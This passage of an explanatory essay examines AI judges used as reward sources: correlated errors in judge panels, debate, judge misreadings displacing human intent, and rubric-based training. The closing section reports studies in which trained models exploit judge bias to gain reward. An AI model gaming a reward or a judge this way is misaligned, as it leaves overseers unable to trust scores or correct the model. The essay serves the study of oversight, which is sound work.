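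They write that the Model Spec is sufficient in theory, but that the rubrics make the grading more accurate in practice. They don't say by how much. People reviewed every rubric and labeled sample responses to check that the rubrics led to the right verdicts. This is a good way to build a test, but it requires human work on every case, which a constitution was supposed to avoid.

### Whether it helps to give reasons

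Recent constitutions rely more on explanation. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, while the one it published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its guidance. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

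A reason could help a judge interpret a rule. If the nurses write "use conservative judgment, because every drug we give adds risks", the judge can tell that they intend the medical meaning. The reason could also help with cases the nurses didn't foresee, such as a new monitoring device that involves no drug. But reasons contain vague words too, and a reason can conflict with the rule it explains. If skipping a drug would be riskier than giving it, it's unclear whether the judge should follow the rule or the reason.

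None of the studies of judges described here compared the same rules with and without reasons, so they offer only indirect hints about whether reasons help a judge follow the author's intent in new cases. Judges using the broad method were told to consider a rule's purpose but not what that purpose was, and they disagreed less on four of the five contested rules. Although the principle about imminent harm stated its purpose, judges still penalized instructions for CPR. That principle also contained detailed restrictions, so the example suggests at most that a stated purpose may not outweigh specific wording.

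Evidence about trained models concerns a different question, whether a model behaves well after training on a document. Guo and Wolfe found that compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They expected some increase because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The figures combine the effects of better training, greater ability and a changed document, so they can't show what the stated reasons contributed.

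Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback, though specific principles gave more control over particular behaviors. A general aim can therefore carry over to many situations. But the researchers warned that this approach leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity, and that its interpretation will depend on its training data. Good behavior on average doesn't show that the model would interpret a borderline case as the people who wrote the principle would.

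A direct test on judges would take fairly few resources. The nurses would write a set of rules with reasons and decide a few hundred borderline cases without showing the judge their decisions. One copy of the judge would get only the rules, another the rules with the reasons, and a third the rules with background text of the same length, to check whether any extra text about the ward helps. The researchers would then compare each copy's verdicts with the nurses' decisions. They should also try a version with plausible but wrong reasons. If the verdicts don't change, the judge is probably inferring the purpose of the rules for itself.

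## Whether agreement among several judges counts as evidence

A hospital could put each query to several AI judges, which researchers call a *panel* or *jury*, and trust the answer when they agree. If five models from different companies all conclude that the sedated man is doing badly, that seems much better evidence than one model's opinion. How much better depends on how likely the models were to make the same mistake.

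### Why panels should help

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majorities become more reliable as groups grow, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Nine independent judges that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. But if the judges are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than a single judge. If each of nine independent judges is right on only 40% of cases like the sedated man, the majority is right on 27%.

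When judges give scores instead of votes, the benefit is a smaller error variance. Suppose each of $n$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 11% of a single judge's. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 56%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%.

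This formula applies only to errors that vary from case to case. If every judge takes sedated patients' mumbling at face value and so scores them two points too high, the panel's average will also be two points too high, no matter how many judges the hospital adds.

A reward model already averages out one judge's scattered errors, so a panel could help mainly by correcting that judge's systematic mistakes. It can do this only if the other judges don't share them.

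### How often judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge counted as wrong when it differed from their most common answer. The errors of two judges correlated at 0.391 on average. Turning the variance formula upside down gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

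$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

These nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, though finding the best judge requires human labels. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

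Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority views. If people split 55 to 45 on an item and all nine judges give the less popular answer, that counts as nine mistakes. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Using models from different companies did not reduce the correlation between judges much. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came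 from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A panel of judges could therefore approve a care assistant's mistakes because its members would have made them too.

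Most of these models are now old, but newer ones also make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model, which scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

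If one good judge does as well as a panel, a developer might prefer to upgrade the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined such upgrades on four datasets, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Of 18 comparisons between a model and the next larger or newer one, only two showed a reliable gain, both between the two smallest Qwen models. No judge was best on every dataset. So a developer who replaces a judge can't assume the new one is better, and a change in a system's scores may come from the judge alone.

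Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest kind of panel, which asks one judge the same question several times. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors in Qwen's repeated answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so asking again helped very little. For the smallest Qwen model, five votes raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlations were lower for MiniMax, at 0.66 to 0.71. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

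### Where voting works better

Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models solve competition mathematics problems independently and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one of them. This picked a correct solution for 56.7% of 30 problems, the highest rate possible with those solutions. The most common answer among the 12 solutions was correct for only 36.7%. A calculation error can produce almost any number, so two models rarely make the same mistake.

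Liu gives a formula for the chance that all $M$ models agree on one wrong answer:

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. The measured floor was close to zero on competition mathematics and 14.3% on general-knowledge questions with ten options.

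When judges choose between two outcomes, there is only one wrong answer, so judges who are wrong always agree and $s$ is 1. Suppose four judges are each right on 70% of queries and their errors correlate at 0.5. According to the formula, all four are wrong on 12% of queries. Under the same model, all four are right on 50%, so a unanimous verdict is wrong about 20% of the time. That is better than the 30% error rate of a single judge, but much worse than the roughly 3% that independent errors would give.

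Shared errors can also disappear when judges get information they lacked. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true statements and changed a number or a name in each. Three small models all accepted the false versions 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was changed, and 18 times as often when a name was changed. When the same models were given a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false statement. On the ward, a patient's chart could similarly correct judges that had misjudged his dose, but no chart shows whether the nurses meant health or contentment.

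### Comparing judges with judges, judges with people, and people with people

Judges may agree because they share a mistake or because they all pick up what people care about. To tell these apart, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 42 judges with one another and with people's scores in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Fifteen of the judges were base models and 27 were trained or otherwise adjusted versions. They scored two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. One set covered community health. The other covered health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, and three people independently rated each of its 1,182 answers.

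On the second set, five of the base models rated the same answers as the people. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

| What they rated | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality (checkable) | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much as people agreed with one another. A developer who looked only at agreement among the judges would have missed this gap. On task quality, which is whether an answer meets requirements a reader can verify, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement among people.

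Noise alone can't explain the gap. If judges and people were measuring the same quality, each with their own random errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about

$$r_{JH} = \sqrt{r_{JJ}\, r_{HH}}$$

where $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between judges and $r_{HH}$ the correlation between people. For linguistic acceptability this gives 0.36, well above the observed 0.207. The ratio of the two, 0.58, estimates how closely the judges' common standard matches the people's. For task quality the ratio is 0.83.

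In the health examples that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people cared more about whether patients could afford the advice and whether it reassured them. These two sets of priorities could easily be two candidate rewards.

### Giving the judge and the person the same target

An average of several people's ratings is easier to match than one person's, as is also true of a majority's labels. On task quality, the judges' correlation with people was 0.418 when measured against one person at a time, but 0.519 when measured against the average of all three people. The correlation between people was 0.474, so a reader who compared it with 0.519 would wrongly conclude that the judges did better than another person.

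Mukherjee and colleagues therefore set aside one person at a time and compared both that person and each judge with the average of the other two. They also averaged the judges' scores to see whether a panel would do better. They reported the results as angles, whose cosines are correlations:

| What they rated | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited panel (estimate) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
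| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging the judges' ratings helped considerably. On the first two ratings, even an unlimited panel of these judges would not match one person, as Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize, but it would come close. A fairer objection is that the panel improves so little after the fifth judge. Five people who agreed with one another as much as these three did would reach about 0.62 on linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.38 for the five judges.

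### Why training changed the spread more than the direction

The judges also used a narrower range of scores than people did. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to fix this on the community health questions by training three open-weight models on human labels. Training increased the spread of the models' scores from 32% to 108% of the spread of people's scores. But the angle between the models' scores and people's hardly changed, from 87.7° to 87.1°, where 90° means no relationship.

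A wider spread of scores doesn't by itself bring a judge's scores closer to people's. Suppose a judge scores three patients 4, 5 and 6, and after training scores them 2, 5 and 8. The spread has tripled, but the correlation with the nurses' scores is the same. When the researchers broke down how the models' scores had changed, at most 3.5% of the change was toward people's scores. The rest exaggerated the models' existing preferences or moved their scores in unrelated directions.

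The trained models' average correlation with people rose from 0.081 to 0.132, which is still very low. This doesn't rule out training, because the labels may have been too noisy to learn from. The health dataset merged its human raters' labels into one set, so nobody knows how well the raters agreed.

The gap between how much the judges agreed with one another and how much they agreed with people also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu. Task quality was the only checkable rating, so the contrast between checkable and subjective ratings needs testing on more ratings of both kinds.

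### Letting the judges debate

Judges could also discuss a case before voting, so that a judge that notices something important can persuade the others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five copies of a small model with a simple vote among them. With a Qwen model, voting averaged 76.9% over seven tasks and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With a Llama model, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. On the task closest to judging, predicting which of two responses people preferred, every method scored between 44% and 54%, so neither was of much use for that task.

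Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each judge treats the others' answers as evidence. If $\alpha_k$ is the weight a judge gives to answer $k$ and $c_k$ is the number of judges it hears giving that answer, its new belief in the right answer, number 1, is

$$p = \frac{\alpha_1 + c_1}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + c_k)}$$

Suppose a judge enters a debate with weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one. It then reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three of the five are right, so its belief in the right answer averages (6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before the debate. The judges' answers move closer together but are on average no more likely to be right, so unanimity after a debate is weaker evidence than unanimity before it.

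This result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another theoretical result, in which debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. Debate could help, for example, if judges with good reasons were more persuasive.

Yang and colleagues found that weak judges improved greatly when they debated strong ones. When the smallest Qwen model debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. A larger Qwen model and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may have just deferred to the stronger one. Pairs of similar ability gained at most 5 points.

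Even these gains are uncertain. When the software couldn't read a judge's first answer, it counted the answer as a vote for response A and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the software reading later answers correctly.

Debate can make existing biases worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge debate a critic and checked how often its verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. One judge's verdict stayed the same 77% of the time before debate, but only 62% after a single round with GPT-4o-mini as critic. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree, which probably explains part of the drop. Bias increased less, and sometimes fell, when another model read several judges' independent verdicts and then wrote its own.

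### Disagreement as a warning

Agreement among judges may be weak evidence that they are right, but disagreement is still a useful sign that a case is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people follow the same written instructions to answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy. In the studies where the people agreed most, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 7.5% of the time when the people were unanimous and 25% of the time when the people were split.

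When researchers in one study clarified the instructions, agreement between people, corrected for chance, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with people. So disagreement among judges can also help a hospital find rules that need rewriting, like the constitutional principles that divided judges in the previous section.

Unlike Mukherjee and colleagues, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The type of question may explain the difference, because whether a text concerns fiscal policy is easier to check than how good an answer is. The people in the Nakamura study were also its three authors, who had drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, so the instructions may have suited the models unusually well.

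Disagreement among judges misses many of the cases where people disagree. Kohli found a correlation of only 0.30 between how divided the judges were and how divided people were. That is still useful for a signal that takes only a few more model calls, and Wang and colleagues found that a single judge's own uncertainty was also a weak guide.

The value of the warning depends on which queries the panel receives. Suppose a panel splits on 60% of queries that divide people and on 20% of the rest:

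| Share of queries that divide people | Chance that people are divided if the panel splits | Chance that people are divided if the panel agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 18% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

A system that queries the panel only where its candidate rewards disagree may be closer to the second row. In that row, people are almost certainly divided when the panel is split, but they are also divided on two thirds of the queries on which the panel agrees.

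### From rating text to extrapolating a reward

None of these studies asked judges to choose between candidate rewards, so their numbers may not apply directly. The formulas still apply because they hold for any scores or votes. Models would probably tend to share mistakes on this task too, since they did so in sentence logic, law, factual claims and ratings of answers. A hospital would have to measure how strongly judges' errors correlate on its own queries.

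Panels may have more trouble extrapolating than they do rating text. When the feedback so far fits several rewards equally well, judges have to rely on their assumptions about what people usually want. In the maze, five judges might all choose the cheese over the corner by default. The developer could not learn from their agreement whether this maze was an exception.

Several models may also be less useful than they seem for suggesting candidate rewards. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found that most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description and attribute much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for the shared prompt,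 but different prompting made the answers more varied. A developer can therefore ask explicitly for unusual readings instead of just adding models.

The three-way comparison is easy to adapt to rewards. Three nurses and five judges would independently answer a few hundred queries on which the candidate rewards disagree. The hospital would then set aside each nurse in turn and compare that nurse's answers, and each judge's, with those of the other two nurses. If the judges agree with one another but match the nurses less well than the nurses match each other, the judges are probably applying a different reward, and adding more judges of the same kind won't reveal which reward the nurses meant.

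## How the judge's reading can replace the human's unnoticed

A hospital can find out that its AI judges are applying a different reward from its nurses by comparing their answers. Without that comparison, there may be no sign of the difference. If a judge is consistent, the learning system becomes more confident in the judge's reading with every answer. It soon treats the ambiguity as resolved, and the nurses never learn that there was one.

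### One habit, counted three times

Suppose the learning system on the ward has two candidate rewards left, health and reported contentment, and treats them as equally likely. It sends the judge three cases on which they disagree, starting with the sedated man, and each time the judge favors reported contentment. The system's designers assumed that each label is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On that assumption, a label for contentment is nine times as likely if the nurses mean contentment as if they mean health, so $n$ such labels move the odds to

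$$\frac{P(\text{contentment} \mid n \text{ labels})}{P(\text{health} \mid n \text{ labels})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^n$$

Three labels bring the system's odds of contentment to 729 to 1, a probability of 99.86%. If the system consults a nurse whenever this probability is below 99%, it still consults one after the second label, when the probability is 98.8%, but not after the third.

The system wrongly treats the three labels as independent, so it counts the same evidence three times. All three come from the judge's single disposition to go by what patients report. If there is a 90% chance that this disposition matches what the nurses mean, the odds of a match are 9 to 1 whether the judge gives one label or a hundred.

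Even 9 to 1 may be too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judge favors contentment whatever the nurses mean, and a 90% chance that its labels are as good as the designers assumed. The odds after $n$ labels for contentment are then

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^n}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^n}$$

| Labels, all for contentment | Independent labels | One disposition, 90% likely to be right | 10% chance of a fixed habit |
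|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 quintillion to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The odds in the last column rise and then fall. A judge that is right 90% of the time should make about two mistakes in twenty labels, so a run of labels that all agree suggests a fixed habit, which is not evidence about the nurses. After the first few labels, further agreement should make the system less confident about what the nurses mean.

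The inflated odds also make later correction harder. If a nurse reviews the sedated man and chooses health, and the system gives her answer the same weight as a label, the odds fall only from 729:1 to 81:1. Three nurses would have to object to restore even odds.

Most systems don't keep explicit odds, but fitting a reward model can have the same effect, because the standard loss counts each label as separate evidence. If a developer trains several candidate rewards on the judge's labels, they will all agree about sedated patients, and a system that chooses its questions by looking for disagreement among the candidates will find none.

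### OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how a judge's reading can enter a careful process. The project asked whether the public agreed with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because the best response was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, so OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same responses by applying the document, so that it could compare the two sets of rankings.

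People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered at the boundaries of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI wanted to compare the public's views with the Model Spec, but it could only compare them with one model's reading of it. Disagreement could therefore mean that people reject a principle or that the ranker misread it. Agreement is also hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. Where the Model Spec is vague, the ranker may have filled in what people usually like. Its rankings would then match the public's even if OpenAI had meant something else, and part of the 80% agreement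 would come from the ranker's training on human preferences.

OpenAI next looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to the public's views. In an automated version of this search, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept the ones that made the ranker agree more with the participants. OpenAI warns that this loop is "anchored to the ranker's interpretation of the spec", so a different base model could produce different results.

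On the ward, such a loop could change a rule that the nurses had no complaint about. Suppose the rule is to keep patients comfortable. The nurses take this to mean that pain shouldn't spoil a patient's day, but the ranker interprets it as deep sedation. The loop tries new wordings and settles on "keep patients awake", which brings the ranker's interpretation in line with the nurses'. But the new rule is worse for people to follow, because patients also need to sleep.

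OpenAI staff who knew the intended reading took part in the internal review, but they could not help at the earlier stage of proposing changes, which required hundreds of thousands of rankings. OpenAI also tried having a researcher read the participants' answers and propose changes. This doesn't scale as well, but in one conversation the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a nuance that the automated method missed.

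This doesn't show that the ranker misread the Model Spec. OpenAI itself disclosed the limitation, and its staff reviewed the proposals before adopting any. But OpenAI relied on the ranker's reading where there were too many questions for the people who knew the answers to handle, and an 80% agreement rate could not have shown whether that reading was the intended one.

### Whose assumptions fill the gap

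When two rewards fit the feedback equally well, something other than the feedback has to decide between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what it is:

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r_1)}{P(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

Here $D$ is the feedback, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the candidate rewards. If both rewards fit the feedback equally well, the fraction after the equals sign is 1, so the feedback doesn't change the odds. The odds before the feedback, called the *prior*, depend on who or what is extrapolating.

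Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a model learning to recognize dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photographs, and so does "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the bottom half". A neural network may learn the background and then misclassify huskies on grass. A person would choose the first description, because people know that a breed's name refers to the animal.

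Paul Christiano proposed a way to use the person's prior, which he called *learning the prior*. Barnes explains a simplified version. People rate how plausible a written set of instructions $z$ is, and how likely each label is if the instructions are true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of rating, and a search then looks for the best instructions:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \Big]$$

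Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its label, and $P_H$ is the probability people would give. The white-pixel rule scores as well as the fluffy-dog rule on the sum, but people find it a strange definition of a breed, so it scores lower on the first term. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns from these labels to handle the rest. The model never has to label a kind of photograph that was missing from its training, because people have already handled the change from snow to grass.

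The nurses on the ward would rate possible definitions of "doing well" and then apply the best one to a sample of sedated patients. To save their time, the hospital could have an AI judge do both jobs. The result would look the same, a sensible definition and labels that follow from it, but the judge's prior would have replaced the nurses' at the only step where the prior matters.

Barnes describes the scheme as more a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is difficult, and some knowledge, such as how to recognize a breed at a glance, may not fit into words. *Notes on learning the prior*, a later overview, also treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan. These problems seem smaller on the ward, where a definition of "doing well" might fit on a page. The hospital could have the judge write down the rule it is following, then ask the nurses how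 plausible that rule is, which takes much less of their time than answering every query.

However, the judge may not follow the written rule. Barnes discusses a version in which the instructions are a neural network with notes on what each part does. If someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", the network and its notes still fit every training photograph. Barnes hopes people would notice that ears, tail and fur make no difference to this detector. If the judge's written rule is to go by health, the nurses could try a similar check by changing only what a patient mumbles and seeing whether the verdict changes.

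### Labeling cases that people have not answered

Using an AI judge means trusting it to go beyond the answers people gave. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether any method could be guaranteed to do this safely. It describes a hypothetical method that gets people's yes-or-no answers on a set of easy cases. The method must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must answer yes to at least one case outside the easy set. It may answer no whenever it is unsure.

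A method that met these modest-looking requirements could be run again on its own output. Its new yes answers would all be right, so they could be added to the easy cases, and the next run would find at least one more. If this always worked, the process would stop only when it had answered every case correctly, including cases so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts to answer them.

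How people revise a concept depends on what they want from it. The post's example is a paragliding event whose organizers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. The organizers could sensibly have put him in either group, and they chose according to their goals. But the easy cases contain only factual answers, not those goals. A method that extrapolates to every case would need to know the goals to make such choices. A method that stops extrapolating in time would also need to know them, because it has to recognize which changes matter to people.

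In the discussion below the post, its author illustrates this with surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image. The dog's organs would all be in working order, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. But nobody would mind if a diamond in a vault were a mirror image. So a system can't determine from the geometry whether "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" still mean what people wanted.

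The post concludes that such a method is probably impossible but doesn't prove it, and commenters raised good objections. One was that the method could return "ambiguous", and a planner could then steer toward situations where the answer is clear. On the ward, the care assistant could manage pain without heavy sedation where possible, so it would rarely need a ruling on patients like the sedated man. It would still need rulings on patients who arrive already sedated.

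Another objection was that nobody can be completely certain of a new answer, and that running the method again cannot create information. If each round has a 99% chance of being safe, a hundred independent rounds have only a 37% chance of all being safe. The author replied that the rounds might just be steps in working out what the original answers imply, so the issue is how much information those answers contain. Another commenter traced the paradox to treating the method's guesses as "just as good as the original examples". The learning system on the ward makes the same mistake when it weights the judge's labels as independent evidence about the nurses.

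An AI judge has more information than the nurses' marks provide, because it has learned about values from a vast amount of human writing. That makes it far more useful than the method in the post, but it has learned mostly about people in general, and these nurses may want something different. According to the post, people could let an uploaded human, a person's mind running on a computer, extrapolate for them if it shared their values. The hospital needs grounds for believing that its judge shares the nurses' values, and the judge's own labels on the disputed cases can't provide those grounds.

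### When several readings are legitimate

Sometimes people have no single reading for the judge to replace. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the deliberation people usually use to choose among them. In one of its examples, a manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could mean productive, good with colleagues or likely to lead, but the model may simply name someone.

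They describe several harms that can follow, two of which bear directly on AI judges. In *normative smuggling*, the model's own criteria replace a person's reasons, while the result looks neutral or inevitable. The manager thinks she has an objective assessment and doesn't know that the model chose between kinds of merit. In *displacement of interpretive authority*, the power to settle a meaning moves from people who must answer for it to the companies that design and deploy the model. When the hospital's ethics committee decides how much awareness a dying patient should give up for pain relief, families can ask for its reasons and object, but they have nobody to ask if an AI judge makes that decision while labeling data.

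This leads Gur-Arieh and colleagues to think that the disagreement among the five judges about Anthropic's 2023 principles reflects a real plurality of reasonable moral positions. They think agreement might be more troubling, because it would suggest that only one reading was possible. The researchers who ran that test, by contrast, looked for ways to make the judges agree.

Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often these harms occur. They also accept that models must often choose a single reading to be useful. Human annotators also settle ambiguous cases without recording their reasons, but a hundred annotators will settle them in different ways, and their disagreement shows up in the data. When one judge labels every case, the data doesn't show this disagreement, and people may take the judge's confident prose as final.

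### Training seeks out the judge's mistakes

A judge's misreading that affects few cases at first can affect many as training proceeds. Suppose the judge and the nurses agree about everything except needless sedation, which the judge scores highly because the patients report contentment. At first, 2% of the care assistant's actions are needless sedation, so the judge matches the nurses on 98% of what the assistant does. But training makes high-scoring actions more common. Once half of the assistant's actions are needless sedation, the judge matches the nurses on only 50%, although the judge hasn't changed.

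*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this by splitting the judge's score $J$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first term is the true reward, which is what people want, $B$ is the judge's bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training raises the total in whatever way is easiest. *Reward hacking* occurs when the gains come from $B$ while the average true reward stalls or falls.

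Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a rubric. The judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

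Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and counted how many of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N J}{\sum w \, N}$$

The sums run over all criteria. For each one, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly marked it as met, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met.

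| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training. By the end of training, the whole panel rejected nearly two thirds of the new credit the judge gave. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

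The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A better judge therefore greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The panel consists of AI models, so these figures measure disagreement with better AI judges rather than with people. The panel's members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. If the panel shares some of the training judge's mistakes, the true exploitation rates are higher than these figures.

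A rubric can also displace what people want even when the judge applies it correctly. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, a panel of three AI models that had the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, which rewards padding. Both preferences come from AI judges, so they don't show which one people would share, but they do show that changing a judge's instructions can reverse its preference.

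A judge's high agreement with the human before training is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which stood in for the human. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't, and on a fixed test both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree. But models trained with the judges that didn't reason got higher and higher scores from those judges, while eventually getting lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

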